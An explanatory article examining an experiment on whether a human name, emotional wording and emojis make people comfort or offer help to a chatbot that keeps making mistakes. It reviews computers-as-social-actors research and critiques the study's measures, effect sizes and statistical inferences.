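# Do human-like cues make people kinder to chatbots? Human identity, emotional expression and non-verbal expression

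## What does helping a chatbot mean, and why would human-like cues matter?

Human-like, or anthropomorphic, cues are design features that make a machine seem more like a person. In a chatbot, they include a human first name, a portrait, a sentence expressing regret or an emoji. Researchers in human–computer interaction have run experiments to test whether such cues make people kinder to chatbots, meaning more willing to comfort them or to help them when they make mistakes.

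In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each person labelled pictures together with a chatbot, for example by deciding whether an animal was a cat or an owl. The chatbot started well, then made repeated mistakes. In the conversation that followed, it apologised, blamed its errors on dust, bad cooling and long hours, and promised to do better. Some people consoled it. One of them said afterwards, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it." Another person said, "It's not alive, it doesn't need to be comforted." These two people had used different versions of the chatbot, one with emojis and one with no human-like cues, but many other things could explain why they disagreed.

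Psychologists call behaviour prosocial when it benefits other people or society as a whole. It is doubtful that a chatbot gains anything from being consoled, so a prosocial response here means behaviour, or a stated intention, that is meant to benefit the chatbot, whether or not it does. People can give emotional support by comforting or reassuring the chatbot, or instrumental support by helping it with a task, such as telling it that the animal it labelled a cat is an owl. A user who finds it silly to console software may still correct the label, because the user wants the pictures labelled properly too. It also matters whether researchers record what people do or ask what they would be willing to do, since saying you would help takes no effort.

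### The cues, and what users make of them

A text chatbot has no body or voice, so its designers can use fewer human features than robot designers can. Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl (2021), in *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents*, and Li and colleagues both work with identity, verbal and non-verbal cues.

Identity cues concern who the chatbot appears to be. Li and colleagues introduced their chatbot to some people as "Jamie", with a cartoon silhouette of a person, and to others as "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. Human identity here means a human name and picture. The chatbot need not claim to be human, and the researchers told everyone beforehand that they would be talking to software.

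Verbal cues come from word choice. One is emotional expression, in which the chatbot uses words to convey feelings such as regret or sadness. For example, it might say "I feel terrible about these mistakes" instead of only reporting that eight labels were wrong. Non-verbal expression covers signals other than words. People use gestures and facial expressions, but a text chatbot is mostly limited to emojis, such as a crying face after an apology.

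The designer chooses all of these, but not how the user interprets them. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, use "cue" only for the feature on display and "signal" for the meaning the perceiver reads into it. Chatbot researchers usually measure the user's interpretation as perceived anthropomorphism, the extent to which the user attributes a mind, intentions and feelings to the machine. Li and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far their chatbot had each of seven such attributes, including free will, desires and beliefs.

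Because users rate how human-like a chatbot seems, a cue can fail to raise the rating or can even lower it. Seeger and colleagues found in an online experiment that non-verbal cues lowered perceived anthropomorphism on their own, but raised it when the chatbot also had verbal or identity cues. So adding emojis to an otherwise machine-like chatbot may make it seem less human.

### Computers as social actors

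The main reason to expect human-like cues to affect helping is the theory that people apply social habits to machines, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, took rules that govern how people treat one another and tested them with a computer in one person's place. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, told a Stanford seminar that even people who knew computers well used rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self" when they judged machines. The theory takes its name from that title and is usually shortened to CASA.

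A 1994 paper on politeness by Nass, Steuer and Tauber became the standard demonstration. People tend to soften a judgement when the person they are judging asks for it. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask about a book and gets a kinder answer than someone else would. In the 1994 experiment, a computer presented students with facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own performance as a tutor. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the machine that had taught them rated it more highly, even though it had no face or voice, called itself "this computer", and used no language that suggested feelings.

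Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained results of this kind by arguing that people apply social rules automatically, without considering whether a computer warrants them. People can therefore respond socially to a machine without believing it has a mind. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) supports this with an experiment that varied how interactive a health website was and whether it had a human-like agent. People judged the site in human terms without consciously attributing humanness to it. If that is right, people who rate a chatbot low on anthropomorphism may still react to it socially, for example by comforting it while insisting that it feels nothing.

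The early experiment closest to helping chatbots tested whether people return a computer's favours. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In one, a computer appeared to search the web for them and produced either very useful or mediocre information. In the other, a computer asked them to help match its colours to human perception by doing as many colour comparisons as they liked. Half did the colour task on the computer that had run the search, and half on another identical computer.

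Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed with the same computer did 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved to the other computer did 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds versus 60) and made fewer mistakes. After poor help, people made more mistakes for the same computer than for a fresh one. The main comparison between groups involves only 38 people, and the test statistics in the short published account look too large for the reported significance levels, so the averages are more trustworthy than the tests.

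Later attempts to repeat this line of work were unsuccessful. In *I’d Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012), a computer gave students either relevant or irrelevant information for a desert-survival puzzle, then asked them to rank colours by brightness. The computer's helpfulness made no detectable difference to how many rankings they did. This is limited evidence against Fogg and Nass's main result. Nobody switched computers, so the experiment lacked the comparison that had produced that result. The number of rankings also varied widely, with an average of 10.9 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 11.5, even after the researchers dropped seven students who did far more than the rest. With 54 students left, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference.

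The politeness result is more doubtful. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the 1994 experiment from its original scripts with 132 people, where the original had ten in each group. In 1994, ratings averaged 5.6 when given on the same computer and 4.5 when given on a different one. In the rerun, both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, because hardly anyone in the early 1990s had used a computer that behaved socially, and such computers are now familiar. Heyselaar also suggests that people who assume all computers share their data may have been polite on either machine.

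Many researchers still start from the theory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems, bases its discussion of politeness on it, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that it should hold for chatbots because they are still new. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, that argument will stop applying once chatbots are familiar. Other researchers are more doubtful, partly because people often treat machines less generously than they treat humans, as *One size fits all?* found with robots.

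In the failed replication, Heyselaar deliberately used a bare machine, as the original experiment had. The result suggests that people are no longer automatically polite to such a machine, but it leaves open whether they would be polite to one with a name, sad wording or emojis. If social habits no longer start automatically, human-like cues may be needed to trigger them.

Nass and Moon left it to later research to find out which cues would do that best, and whether several cues simply add up or strengthen one another. Lombard and Xu have since proposed a ranking. They class faces, eye gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and human-like or animal-like shapes as primary cues, each sufficient to evoke a social response. They class language as secondary because its effect depends on how it is worded. A text chatbot has very few of the primary cues, which is a reason to expect its design to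 have modest effects. Emojis are hard to place in this ranking, since people type them like words and many of them are drawings of faces.

### Two kinds of empathy

Besides habit, social emotions might also lead people from a cue to a kind act. *Prosocial behavior towards machines* (2021), a review of research on why people help machines, includes social emotions towards the machine among the causes. Empathy is the obvious candidate, and psychologists divide it into two kinds. Cognitive empathy is understanding another's situation from their point of view, and affective empathy is feeling sympathy, warmth or compassion for them. A user might understand that dust and heat would spoil anybody's work but feel nothing for the chatbot, or might feel sorry for it without thinking about its circumstances.

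Definitions of the affective kind vary. Li and colleagues introduce it as experiencing another's emotions, but the scale they used measures how sympathetic, softhearted, warm, compassionate, tender and moved people felt, which is closer to caring about someone than to sharing that person's feelings. The caring definition is easier to apply to a chatbot because it does not require the chatbot to have emotions.

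Cognitive and affective empathy do not always drive the same behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a study in which cognitive empathy influenced whether teenagers intervened against cyberbullying, but affective empathy did not. They also cite a study in which affective empathy predicted how much people shared, while cognitive empathy had little effect.

### How to read the experiments

Suppose researchers want to know whether a human name, sad wording and emojis make people comfort a chatbot more. They build eight chatbots, one for each combination of the three cues, and assign people at random so that each person meets just one of them. This is a 2×2×2 design, with three cues and two settings for each. The researchers then score the comfort that each person offers from 0 to 10. These are the invented averages:

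| | Plain wording, no emojis | Plain wording, emojis | Sad wording, no emojis | Sad wording, emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot name | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Human name | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A main effect is the average difference that one cue makes across all versions of the other cues. The four chatbots with sad wording average 5 and the four with plain wording average 3, so the main effect of sad wording is 2 points. The averages are 4.5 with emojis and 3.5 without, so the main effect of emojis is 1 point. The name has no effect.

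Yet in the table, emojis add nothing to plain wording and 2 points to sad wording, never exactly 1 point. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cue depends on whether another is present. If emojis strengthened sad wording only when the chatbot had a human name, that would be a three-way interaction.

The design uses participants efficiently because everyone counts towards the estimate for all three cues. With 240 people, each main effect compares 120 with 120, but the average for each combination in the table comes from only 30, so claims about particular combinations are less certain.

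Researchers usually call an effect significant when a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than one time in twenty if the cue did nothing (written p < .05). This tests only whether an effect exists. With enough participants, even a trivial effect will be significant, so its size has to be measured separately.

The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A similar measure, g, corrects for small samples. If the scores of people who met the same chatbot have a standard deviation of 2 points, sad wording has a d of 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and emojis have a d of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Heyselaar follows a common convention in treating 0.5 as a medium effect.

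Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in an outcome that a cue accounts for. Variation here is the average squared distance from the overall average. Sad wording puts half of the people 1 point above the overall average and half 1 point below it, which adds 1² = 1 to the variation. Emojis shift people by half a point either way, which adds 0.5² = 0.25, and the interaction adds another 0.25. Differences among people who met the same chatbot add 2² = 4. The total is 5.5, so η² is 1 ÷ 5.5, or about .18, for sad wording and 0.25 ÷ 5.5, or about .05, for emojis.

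An η² of .05 and a d of 0.5 can describe the same 1-point gap. The η² is much smaller because it uses squared differences, and squaring shrinks small effects much more than large ones. For two groups of equal size and no other cues, η² = d² ÷ (d² + 4), so a d of 0.5 corresponds to an η² of about .06, and a d of 0.2 to about .01. The η² for emojis in the example is slightly lower than .06 because the wording also adds to the total variation.

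## How was the effect of the three cues tested?

Li and colleagues staged a failure so that people would meet a chatbot that was visibly in trouble. Some earlier researchers had instead studied empathy by asking people to imagine someone else's situation.

### The task and the conversation

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to be at least 21, speak English as their first language and feel comfortable using chatbots. After the researchers excluded 23 people who failed attention checks, 244 remained, aged 21 to 50, and about 71% of them had at least an undergraduate degree. Each earned £3 for roughly 20 minutes. The results may not hold for people who dislike chatbots, since the entry rules excluded them.

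Participants first gave their age, gender and education and answered five questions about their attitude to AI, such as whether they found it exciting or dangerous. They were then told that they would be dealing with software. The chatbot introduced itself and explained the job, and everyone had a practice round.

Each person labelled 20 pictures with a chatbot. They had to say whether there was a bus in six of the pictures, whether the animal in another eight was a cat or an owl, and which type of fruit was in the remaining six. For each picture, the chatbot suggested a label, the person chose one, and the screen then showed the correct answer. The pair succeeded only if both were right. The chatbot was right on the first 12 pictures and wrong on the last 8, so the pair failed on those 8 whatever the person chose.

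The researchers then told participants that the next step was to explore why the chatbot had performed so poorly. The chatbot apologised, explained its errors over four rounds of chat, and finally promised to improve. At one point it asked people to imagine "your workspace being filled with dust". Li and colleagues adapted this sequence from an earlier study of how an AI can win back trust after a failure. They chose these excuses because heat, dust and long running times do make computers fail, and because people also know what it is like to work in bad conditions.

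Every version of the chatbot told this story, so even the baseline version said sorry, mentioned its long hours and promised to try harder, rather like an overworked employee. The results show what a name, sad wording or emojis add to a story that already invites some sympathy. These cues could have a larger or smaller effect when a chatbot simply reports an error.

### Eight versions of one chatbot

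The chatbot was called "Jamie" in half of the versions and "AI-Bot-002" in the other half. The name Jamie suits any gender, and Jamie's silhouette showed only the back of a head, because a face might have influenced people through its expression, gender or ethnicity. The researchers acknowledge that this made the comparison cleaner but the cue weaker. They also suggest that a plain logo would have been a better contrast than a robot picture. A robot with a serial number is still a kind of character, and some people may warm to it.

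Everyone knew that Jamie was software, so any kindness the name produced did not depend on deception. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how people would behave if they believed they were talking to a human.

Emotional expression varied only in the conversation after the labelling. In half of the versions, the chatbot expressed sorrow, sadness, self-blame and helplessness, while in the other half it listed the causes of its errors as plain facts.

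For non-verbal expression, the chatbot either added fitting emojis to its messages or used none. This cue overlaps with the emotional one, because an emoji after an apology also expresses a feeling. Of the 30 people who met the chatbot with emojis as its only human-like cue, 10 said afterwards that they had comforted it because it seemed sad. Its wording expressed no sadness, so they must have got the idea from the emojis or the story. The experiment would separate the two cues better if the emojis expressed no emotion.

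The researchers assigned people at random to one of the eight combinations:

| Name and picture | Wording | Emojis | People | Average perceived anthropomorphism (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Bot-002, robot | Factual | No | 30 | 1.98 |
| AI-Bot-002, robot | Factual | Yes | 30 | 2.67 |
| AI-Bot-002, robot | Emotional | No | 31 | 3.64 |
| AI-Bot-002, robot | Emotional | Yes | 31 | 4.49 |
| Jamie, silhouette | Factual | No | 31 | 2.97 |
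| Jamie, silhouette | Factual | Yes | 30 | 3.18 |
| Jamie, silhouette | Emotional | No | 31 | 4.17 |
| Jamie, silhouette | Emotional | Yes | 30 | 4.25 |

With about 122 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment had around an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.36 standard deviations. A difference between two single versions, with 30 people in each, would have to be about twice as large to be detected as reliably. When comparing the versions on helping, the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and attitude to AI, so that chance differences between groups, such as more AI enthusiasts in one, would not be mistaken for the effect of a cue.

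GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote the chatbot's greeting, which used the person's nickname, and its first reply to each message. The apology, explanations and promise came from fixed scripts. The instructions to GPT-4 described the task, set each of the three cues, and told it to politely decline requests that broke its rules. Two of the researchers later read GPT-4's replies separately to check that each matched its assigned version.

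This arrangement made the conversations similar but not identical, because GPT-4 replied to what each person had written. Someone who opened with a kind word may have received a warm reply that prompted another. Some of a cue's apparent effect on comforting could therefore have built up over the four rounds.

### Did the cues make the chatbot seem more human?

Researchers usually include a manipulation check, which measures whether participants perceived the feature that the researchers varied. Li and colleagues measured perceived anthropomorphism for this, with a scale they adapted from *Designing Anthropomorphic Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2018). They also took the division into identity, verbal and non-verbal cues from that paper.

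All three cues raised the ratings, but emotional wording had by far the largest effect. It raised the average from 2.70 to 4.14 and accounted for 24% of the variation (η² = .24). The human name and picture raised the average from 3.21 to 3.64 (η² = .02), and emojis raised it from 3.20 to 3.65 (η² = .03). No version scored much above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people generally did not agree that even the most human-like chatbots had minds.

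Because the cues differed in strength, comparisons between them are hard to interpret. If sad wording increases helping more than a name does, that could be because feelings matter more than identity, or because the experiment used a strong emotional cue and a weak identity cue. A photograph of a face and a short life story might have made Jamie a much stronger cue.

The scale may also be less sensitive to the name and picture than to emotional expression. One of its seven statements is about experiencing emotions, which the emotional chatbot claimed to do, while a silhouette has little bearing on whether something has free will. Asking people whether the chatbot had a human name or had expressed feelings would have been more direct. A few people seem to have noticed the name, since they later called the chatbot "Jamie", "him" or "her".

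In this study, emojis alone raised the average rating of how human the chatbot seemed from 1.98 to 2.67, though the comparison involves only 60 people. Seeger and colleagues found the opposite, that non-verbal cues on their own made a chatbot seem less human. The setting may explain the difference, because an emoji that follows an apology for eight mistakes has an obvious emotional meaning that an emoji in a routine exchange may lack. Seeger and colleagues also found that perceived anthropomorphism depended heavily on whether the chatbot's task was typical of computers or of humans, so the same emoji could have different effects in different tasks.

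### Scoring the comfort people gave

The researchers measured emotional support by analysing what people typed to the chatbot. The 244 participants each completed four rounds, producing 976 messages, and raters scored each message from 1 to 9. Messages scored 1 to 3 if they ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings (for example, "That's not true!"). They scored 4 to 6 if they offered limited support through sympathy, hope or explanation (for example, "That's okay, don't worry. We all make mistakes."). They scored 7 to 9 if they explicitly recognised the chatbot's feelings and offered support or a solution. In one of these, the writer said that somebody must be responsible for such problems and told the chatbot "not to feel unlucky", because the causes were beyond its control.

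The scale derives from one that the communication researcher Brant Burleson developed in the 1980s to study how people comfort each other. A message scores higher the more fully it acknowledges and explains the other person's feelings. Zdybel (2015), in *Emotional Support*, illustrates the original scale with a friend who was not invited to a party. Telling the friend that "it's just an old party" scores low, saying sorry scores in the middle, and saying that you know how much it hurts, and why, scores high.

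This causes a problem when some of the chatbots voice no feelings. Suppose the chatbot says that dust has interfered with its equipment. A sensible reply is to ask who cleans the room, especially as the researchers had just asked people to explore the reasons for the errors. That reply is helpful and civil, but it would probably score near the bottom. To reach the top band, the user would have to recognise feelings that the chatbot has not mentioned. When the chatbot says it is sad, "don't be sad" is an easy answer. Some of the gap between the versions could therefore reflect how much each chatbot gave people to respond to, rather than how kindly people felt towards it.

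The same scale has given similar results when the person in trouble is human. In *What to Say When Seeking Support Online* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2020), 703 students replied to forum posts about a problem with a job or a university major. Replies scored higher when the post also gave the writer's location, major and occupation than when it only described the problem. This supports the idea that identity cues draw out better comfort, and shows that the scores depend on what the post contains even when the problem is the same.

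The scale cannot distinguish people who care from people who were given an obvious thing to say. Defenders of the measure can reply that this is how comforting works, since people who express their distress get more comfort than people who hide it. That reply is fair if the question is whether sad wording leads people to type more comforting things, but weaker if the question is whether it makes them care more.

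A smaller problem is that each person's score was the average of their four messages, so a low score in Li and colleagues' data can conceal a kind message. Someone who writes one very supportive message (7) and three brief ones (2 each) averages 3.25, less than someone who types "don't worry" four times and scores 4 each time. *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations* covers 223 conversations in which listeners had trained to give strong, moderate or weak support. Scores for single turns and ratings of whole conversations predicted the outcomes differently. Even among the listeners trained to be most supportive, only 24% of turns scored in the top band.

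The researchers then took the base-10 logarithm of each person's average, because the spread of scores differed too much between the groups for their statistical test. The group averages on this log scale range from 0.24 to 0.64, or about 1.7 to 4.4 on the original scale. So the typical person in each group scored in the bottom band or just inside the middle one.

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 8, and about six times as much as a rise from 8 to 9. The results therefore depend heavily on distinctions at the bottom of the scale, where the meaning of the numbers is least clear. In Burleson's original, the three lowest levels are, in ascending order, condemning the other's feelings, challenging them and ignoring them. If Li and colleagues had followed it exactly, an average of 1.7 would mean that people mostly condemned or challenged the feelings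 of a chatbot that expressed none. Their raters more likely gave a 1 to any message without support, hostile or not. Li and colleagues say only that the finer levels depend on the strength of the support.

The original also rates only words, as Zdybel points out. Li and colleagues do not say how they scored emojis in people's replies. If people tended to answer emojis with emojis, the way these were scored could have affected the groups differently.

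### Who did the scoring

Two raters first scored the same 120 messages, from 30 people, to check how well they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was .84, which is high. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. They settled their differences by discussion and divided the other 856 messages between them, so most messages had only one rater. Pan and colleagues also divided their messages among raters, but three raters first scored about 30% of them, compared with 12% here.

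Li and colleagues do not say whether the raters knew which chatbot each person had met. Even if the raters weren't told, a message that begins "Jamie" would partly reveal it. High agreement between raters does not rule out bias, because two raters who both expect the emotional chatbot to get more comfort can skew their ratings in the same direction.

Evidence from other fields suggests how much blinding could matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of medical trials, includes a study that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials and found that the unblinded assessors overstated benefits on subjective scales by about 0.2 standard deviations. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* compares 83 pairs of similar experiments, one blind and one not. The non-blind experiment showed the larger effect in 63% of the pairs, and its effect was larger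 by 0.55 on average (measured as g).

A written scoring scheme probably leaves less room for bias than many judgements in medicine and biology. But the name and picture increased comforting by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.2 would explain most of the effect. Researchers could easily test for this bias by removing the names from the 976 messages and having new raters score them blind.

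### Asking people whether they would help

Researchers measured instrumental support with a single statement. After the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they were willing to help the chatbot when it ran into trouble, for instance by correcting a wrong label. The average was 3.94, so many people were already near the top of the scale and had little room to score higher. With only one statement, researchers also cannot check whether participants answer related statements consistently, as they can with the seven statements on anthropomorphism.

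Participants could not act on their answers, because the labelling was over and users cannot clean a chatbot's server room from a web page. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest that future studies record actual corrections, and that the chatbot could blame its training data instead of its hardware, since users can improve the data by supplying good labels.

The comforting messages are better evidence, because people wrote them during the conversation without being asked to be kind. But they took little extra effort, since participants had to type something in each round anyway, and a kind sentence takes only a few seconds longer than a neutral one.

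The measure of comforting is the average of four scores, on a nine-point scale, for what people did during the chat. The measure of willingness to give practical help is a single answer on a five-point scale, given afterwards, when people had time to reflect. Emojis increased comforting but left willingness unchanged. This could mean that emojis inspire sympathy but not practical help, that they affect only what people do during the chat, or that the single question was too coarse to detect a small change. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure both kinds of help in both ways.

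### Scripted lines and today's chatbots

The paper appeared in 2025, but its chatbot used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and only for greetings and short replies. Whatever people wrote, the chatbot then moved on to its next scripted complaint about dust or heat. A current model would answer their questions, remember what they said and adjust its tone to theirs.

The script makes it easier to isolate the effect of a cue. If a researcher tells a current model to sound sad and lets it write everything, it may also write longer messages, ask more questions or pay closer attention to the user. Any of these could make people kinder, and the researcher would not know which one did. Because Li and colleagues fixed most of the text, they can more confidently attribute a difference between two groups to the cue. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a cue can have an effect and in which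 direction.

The results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be now. A fluent model with no name and no emojis may already seem more human than the plainest chatbot in the study, which scored 1.98. Adding a name might make little difference, or it might make more because the rest of the conversation makes the name believable. Li and colleagues leave this question to future research and list the lack of more advanced language abilities as a limitation of their study.

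Göbel, Betke and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Chatbot Familiarity and Frequency of Use on Human-Likeness*, found that users' familiarity with chatbots accounted for 6.2% of the variation in how human-like they found them, and frequency of use for 5.4%. Both shares are larger than those for the name or the emojis in Li and colleagues' check, though the two studies measured somewhat different things. Li and colleagues asked about people's attitude to AI but not how often they used chatbots, so we cannot tell from their results whether experienced users react more or less to a sad message.

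The chatbot's mistake is also dated. People who use current models know that these models can tell an owl from a cat, and may find it odd that dust would stop them. A researcher repeating the experiment today would need a mistake that people would believe, and might find that some mistakes attract more sympathy than others.

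## Which cue raised which kind of help, and by how much?

Each of the three cues led people to comfort the chatbot more, but only emotional expression detectably raised their stated willingness to give it practical help. The table gives the main effects. Li and colleagues adjusted their tests for participants' backgrounds and attitudes toward AI.

| Kind of help | Cue | Average without the cue | Average with the cue | F | p | η² | d |
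|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting (log scale) | Emojis | .35 | .48 | 20.47 | <.001 | .071 | 0.58 |
| Comforting (log scale) | Emotional expression | .35 | .48 | 13.82 | <.001 | .048 | 0.48 |
| Comforting (log scale) | Human identity | .38 | .46 | 6.86 | .009 | .024 | 0.34 |
| Willingness to give practical help (1–5) | Emotional expression | 3.76 | 4.11 | 4.41 | .037 | .016 | 0.27 |
| Willingness to give practical help (1–5) | Human identity | 3.82 | 4.06 | 2.01 | .158 | .007 | 0.18 |
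| Willingness to give practical help (1–5) | Emojis | 3.92 | 3.96 | 0.60 | .441 | .002 | 0.10 |

The paper gives everything here except the d values and the practical-help averages for human identity and emojis, which follow from its other figures. (Its appendix prints 4.14 instead of 4.41 for emotional expression and practical help. That looks like a slip, because the reported t of 2.10 squares to 4.41.)

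F measures the gap between two groups relative to the gap that chance alone would tend to produce. For a cue with two settings, the square root of F is t, the gap divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly how far an estimated gap tends to be from the true one. For the effect of emojis on comforting, t is 4.52.

The gap of 4.52 standard errors can also be expressed as d, the gap in standard deviations. With 244 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the gap is 2/√244, or 0.128 standard deviations, so d is 4.52 × 0.128 = 0.58. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives the general formula as d ≈ 2t/√N.

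Lakens also describes a more intuitive way to express d, as the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw emojis was more comforting than a randomly chosen person who did not. If emojis made no difference, that chance would be 50%. With a d of 0.58, it is about 66%. The figure is about 63% for emotional expression and 59% for human identity. These differences are real, but many people still comforted a chatbot without emojis more than others comforted one with them.

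Two of the effects on comforting are about medium by the usual labels (a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Lakens calls these labels arbitrary and points out that an intervention with a d of only 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. Whether someone comforts a chatbot matters much less, so it is more useful to compare the cues with one another and to look at people's actual scores.

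### Did emojis really matter most?

In the table, emojis have the largest estimated effect on comforting and the human name and picture have the smallest, but 244 people are too few to establish that order. Every d in the table has a standard error of 0.128, so each could easily be off by 0.25 in either direction. The true effect on comforting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 for emojis, 0.2 to 0.7 for emotional expression and 0.1 to 0.6 for human identity.

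Two ranges can overlap even when the effects differ, so it is better to test the gap between the effects directly. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Suppose two identical experiments produce p-values of .2 and .005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and call the second strong evidence. The results are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. Because both results are uncertain, the gap's standard error is √2 times that of either one. The gap is therefore about 1.1 of its own standard errors (1.53/√2), and chance often produces a gap of that size.

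The groups were almost equal in size, so the estimates for the three cues are nearly independent and the same calculation works here. The test statistic for the gap between emojis and human identity is (4.52 − 2.62)/√2, or about 1.3, and it would have to be about 2 to count as significant. If the two cues had the same true effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 18% of the time. The statistics for the other two gaps are smaller, at 0.6 for emojis against emotional expression and 0.8 for emotional expression against human identity. If the true gap between emojis and human identity is as large as the estimate, a new experiment would need about 1,050 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

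The lead of emojis over emotional expression is even weaker, because it seems to come entirely from the statistical adjustment. In the unadjusted averages, for each cue, people who met it averaged .48 and people who did not averaged .35. To three decimal places, the gap is slightly larger for emotional expression (about .133) than for emojis (about .128), yet emotional expression has a much lower F.

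Random assignment probably left the groups a little uneven. If the groups that met the emotional chatbots included more people who are kind to chatbots anyway, the adjustment would reduce the effect attributed to the wording. The same thing seems to have happened with practical help, where the d for emotional expression is about 0.34 in the plain averages and 0.27 after adjustment. Li and colleagues were right to adjust, since they had measured background and attitude before anyone met the chatbot. But the order reverses without the adjustment, so it is not a sound basis for a theory.

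The comparison between emotional expression and emojis is more secure. Emotional expression made the chatbot seem far more human than emojis did. Its effect on ratings of perceived anthropomorphism was a d of about 1.2, compared with about 0.4 for emojis. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the two cues increased comforting by about the same amount. If people comforted a chatbot in proportion to how human it seemed, emotional expression should have increased comforting about three times as much as emojis did. Emojis must therefore have encouraged comforting in some way that the ratings of mind and free will did not capture. Perhaps a crying face makes it obvious what kind of reply is appropriate.

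### Practical help

Only emotional expression had a significant effect on practical help, but this doesn't show that it works and the other two cues do not. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, describe that inference as very common and incorrect. Two effects of the same size can produce one significant and one non-significant result, so researchers have to test the difference between the effects to show that they differ.

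For willingness to help, the t-values are 2.10 for emotional expression and 1.42 for human identity, which makes the t-value for the difference between them roughly (2.10 − 1.42)/√2, or 0.5. For the difference between emotional expression and emojis, it is roughly 0.9. So we have no good evidence that emotional expression increased willingness to help more than a human name and picture or emojis did.

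Li and colleagues predicted that each cue would increase both kinds of help. They describe the prediction about emotional expression as fully supported and the predictions about human identity and emojis as partially supported. These labels accurately reflect which tests had p-values below .05, but they make the cues look more different than they are.

We can also conclude little from the non-significant result for human identity alone. If a human name and picture really did increase willingness to help by the estimated 0.18 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect the effect less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 1,000 people. The experiment does give some evidence that any effect of emojis on willingness is modest, because the data fit poorly with an effect much above 0.35 standard deviations.

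The significant result is shaky too, for two reasons:

- **Several tests.** Li and colleagues tested three cues on practical help. If none of them did anything, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least one would come out below .05. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .017 here, and emotional expression (p = .037) does not pass it. Human identity does pass it for comforting (p = .009).
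- **Exaggeration.** With 244 people, an effect has to look at least 0.25 standard deviations large to be significant. If the true effect of emotional expression is 0.15, the only way for it to be significant is for the experiment to overestimate it. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that small samples inflate effects in this way. An estimate of 0.27 is barely above the minimum, so the true effect could well be smaller.

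Taken at face value, the increase from 3.76 to 4.11 is a noticeable change in what people say. It is as if about one person in three moved up one step on the five-point scale, for example from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree".

Emojis provide the best evidence that a cue can affect one kind of help more than the other. Their t is 4.52 for comforting and 0.77 for practical help, and the difference between the two effects has a t of about 2.7 if the two kinds of help are unrelated. If people who comforted the chatbot also tended to be more willing to give it practical help, as seems likely, the evidence is a little stronger. The t for the difference is only about 1.1 for emotional expression and 0.8 for human identity, so those cues may well affect both kinds of help equally.

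Li and colleagues suggest that emojis trigger social habits without people noticing. They think people responded automatically in the chat, but the questionnaire made them stop and think, so the emojis no longer affected their responses. This fits the theory that people treat computers as social actors, but it is hard to test with this experiment, which didn't measure automatic responses. Some people also gave a conscious reason for comforting the emoji-only chatbot, saying that it seemed sad. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

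A more mundane explanation is that the single question about practical help was too coarse to detect a small effect. But it would have had to miss most of a medium-sized effect of emojis while still detecting an effect of emotional expression.

### How much comfort did people actually give?

On the nine-point scale, emojis and emotional expression each raised the typical score from about 2.2 to about 3.0, and human identity raised it from about 2.4 to 2.9. These scores are converted from averages of logarithms. An average of .35 becomes 2.2 (10 to the power of .35), and .48 becomes 3.0.

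"Typical" here refers to the geometric mean, the result of averaging the logarithms of the scores and then converting back. It is usually lower than the ordinary average because a few very high scores pull it up less. When the logarithms follow a bell curve, it estimates the median, the score of the person in the middle (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025, *Analyzing lognormal data*).

They also recommend describing such effects as ratios, but that advice is for quantities with a true zero, such as weight or concentration. A comfort score has no true zero, so a message that scores 4 is not twice as comforting as one that scores 2, just as Motulsky and colleagues note that 200 °C is not twice as hot as 100 °C. It is safer to say that the typical score rose by 0.8 on a scale that spans 8 points than that emojis made people about 35% more comforting.

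Since 3 is still in the lowest band, most people offered little comfort even when they saw a crying face or an expression of regret.

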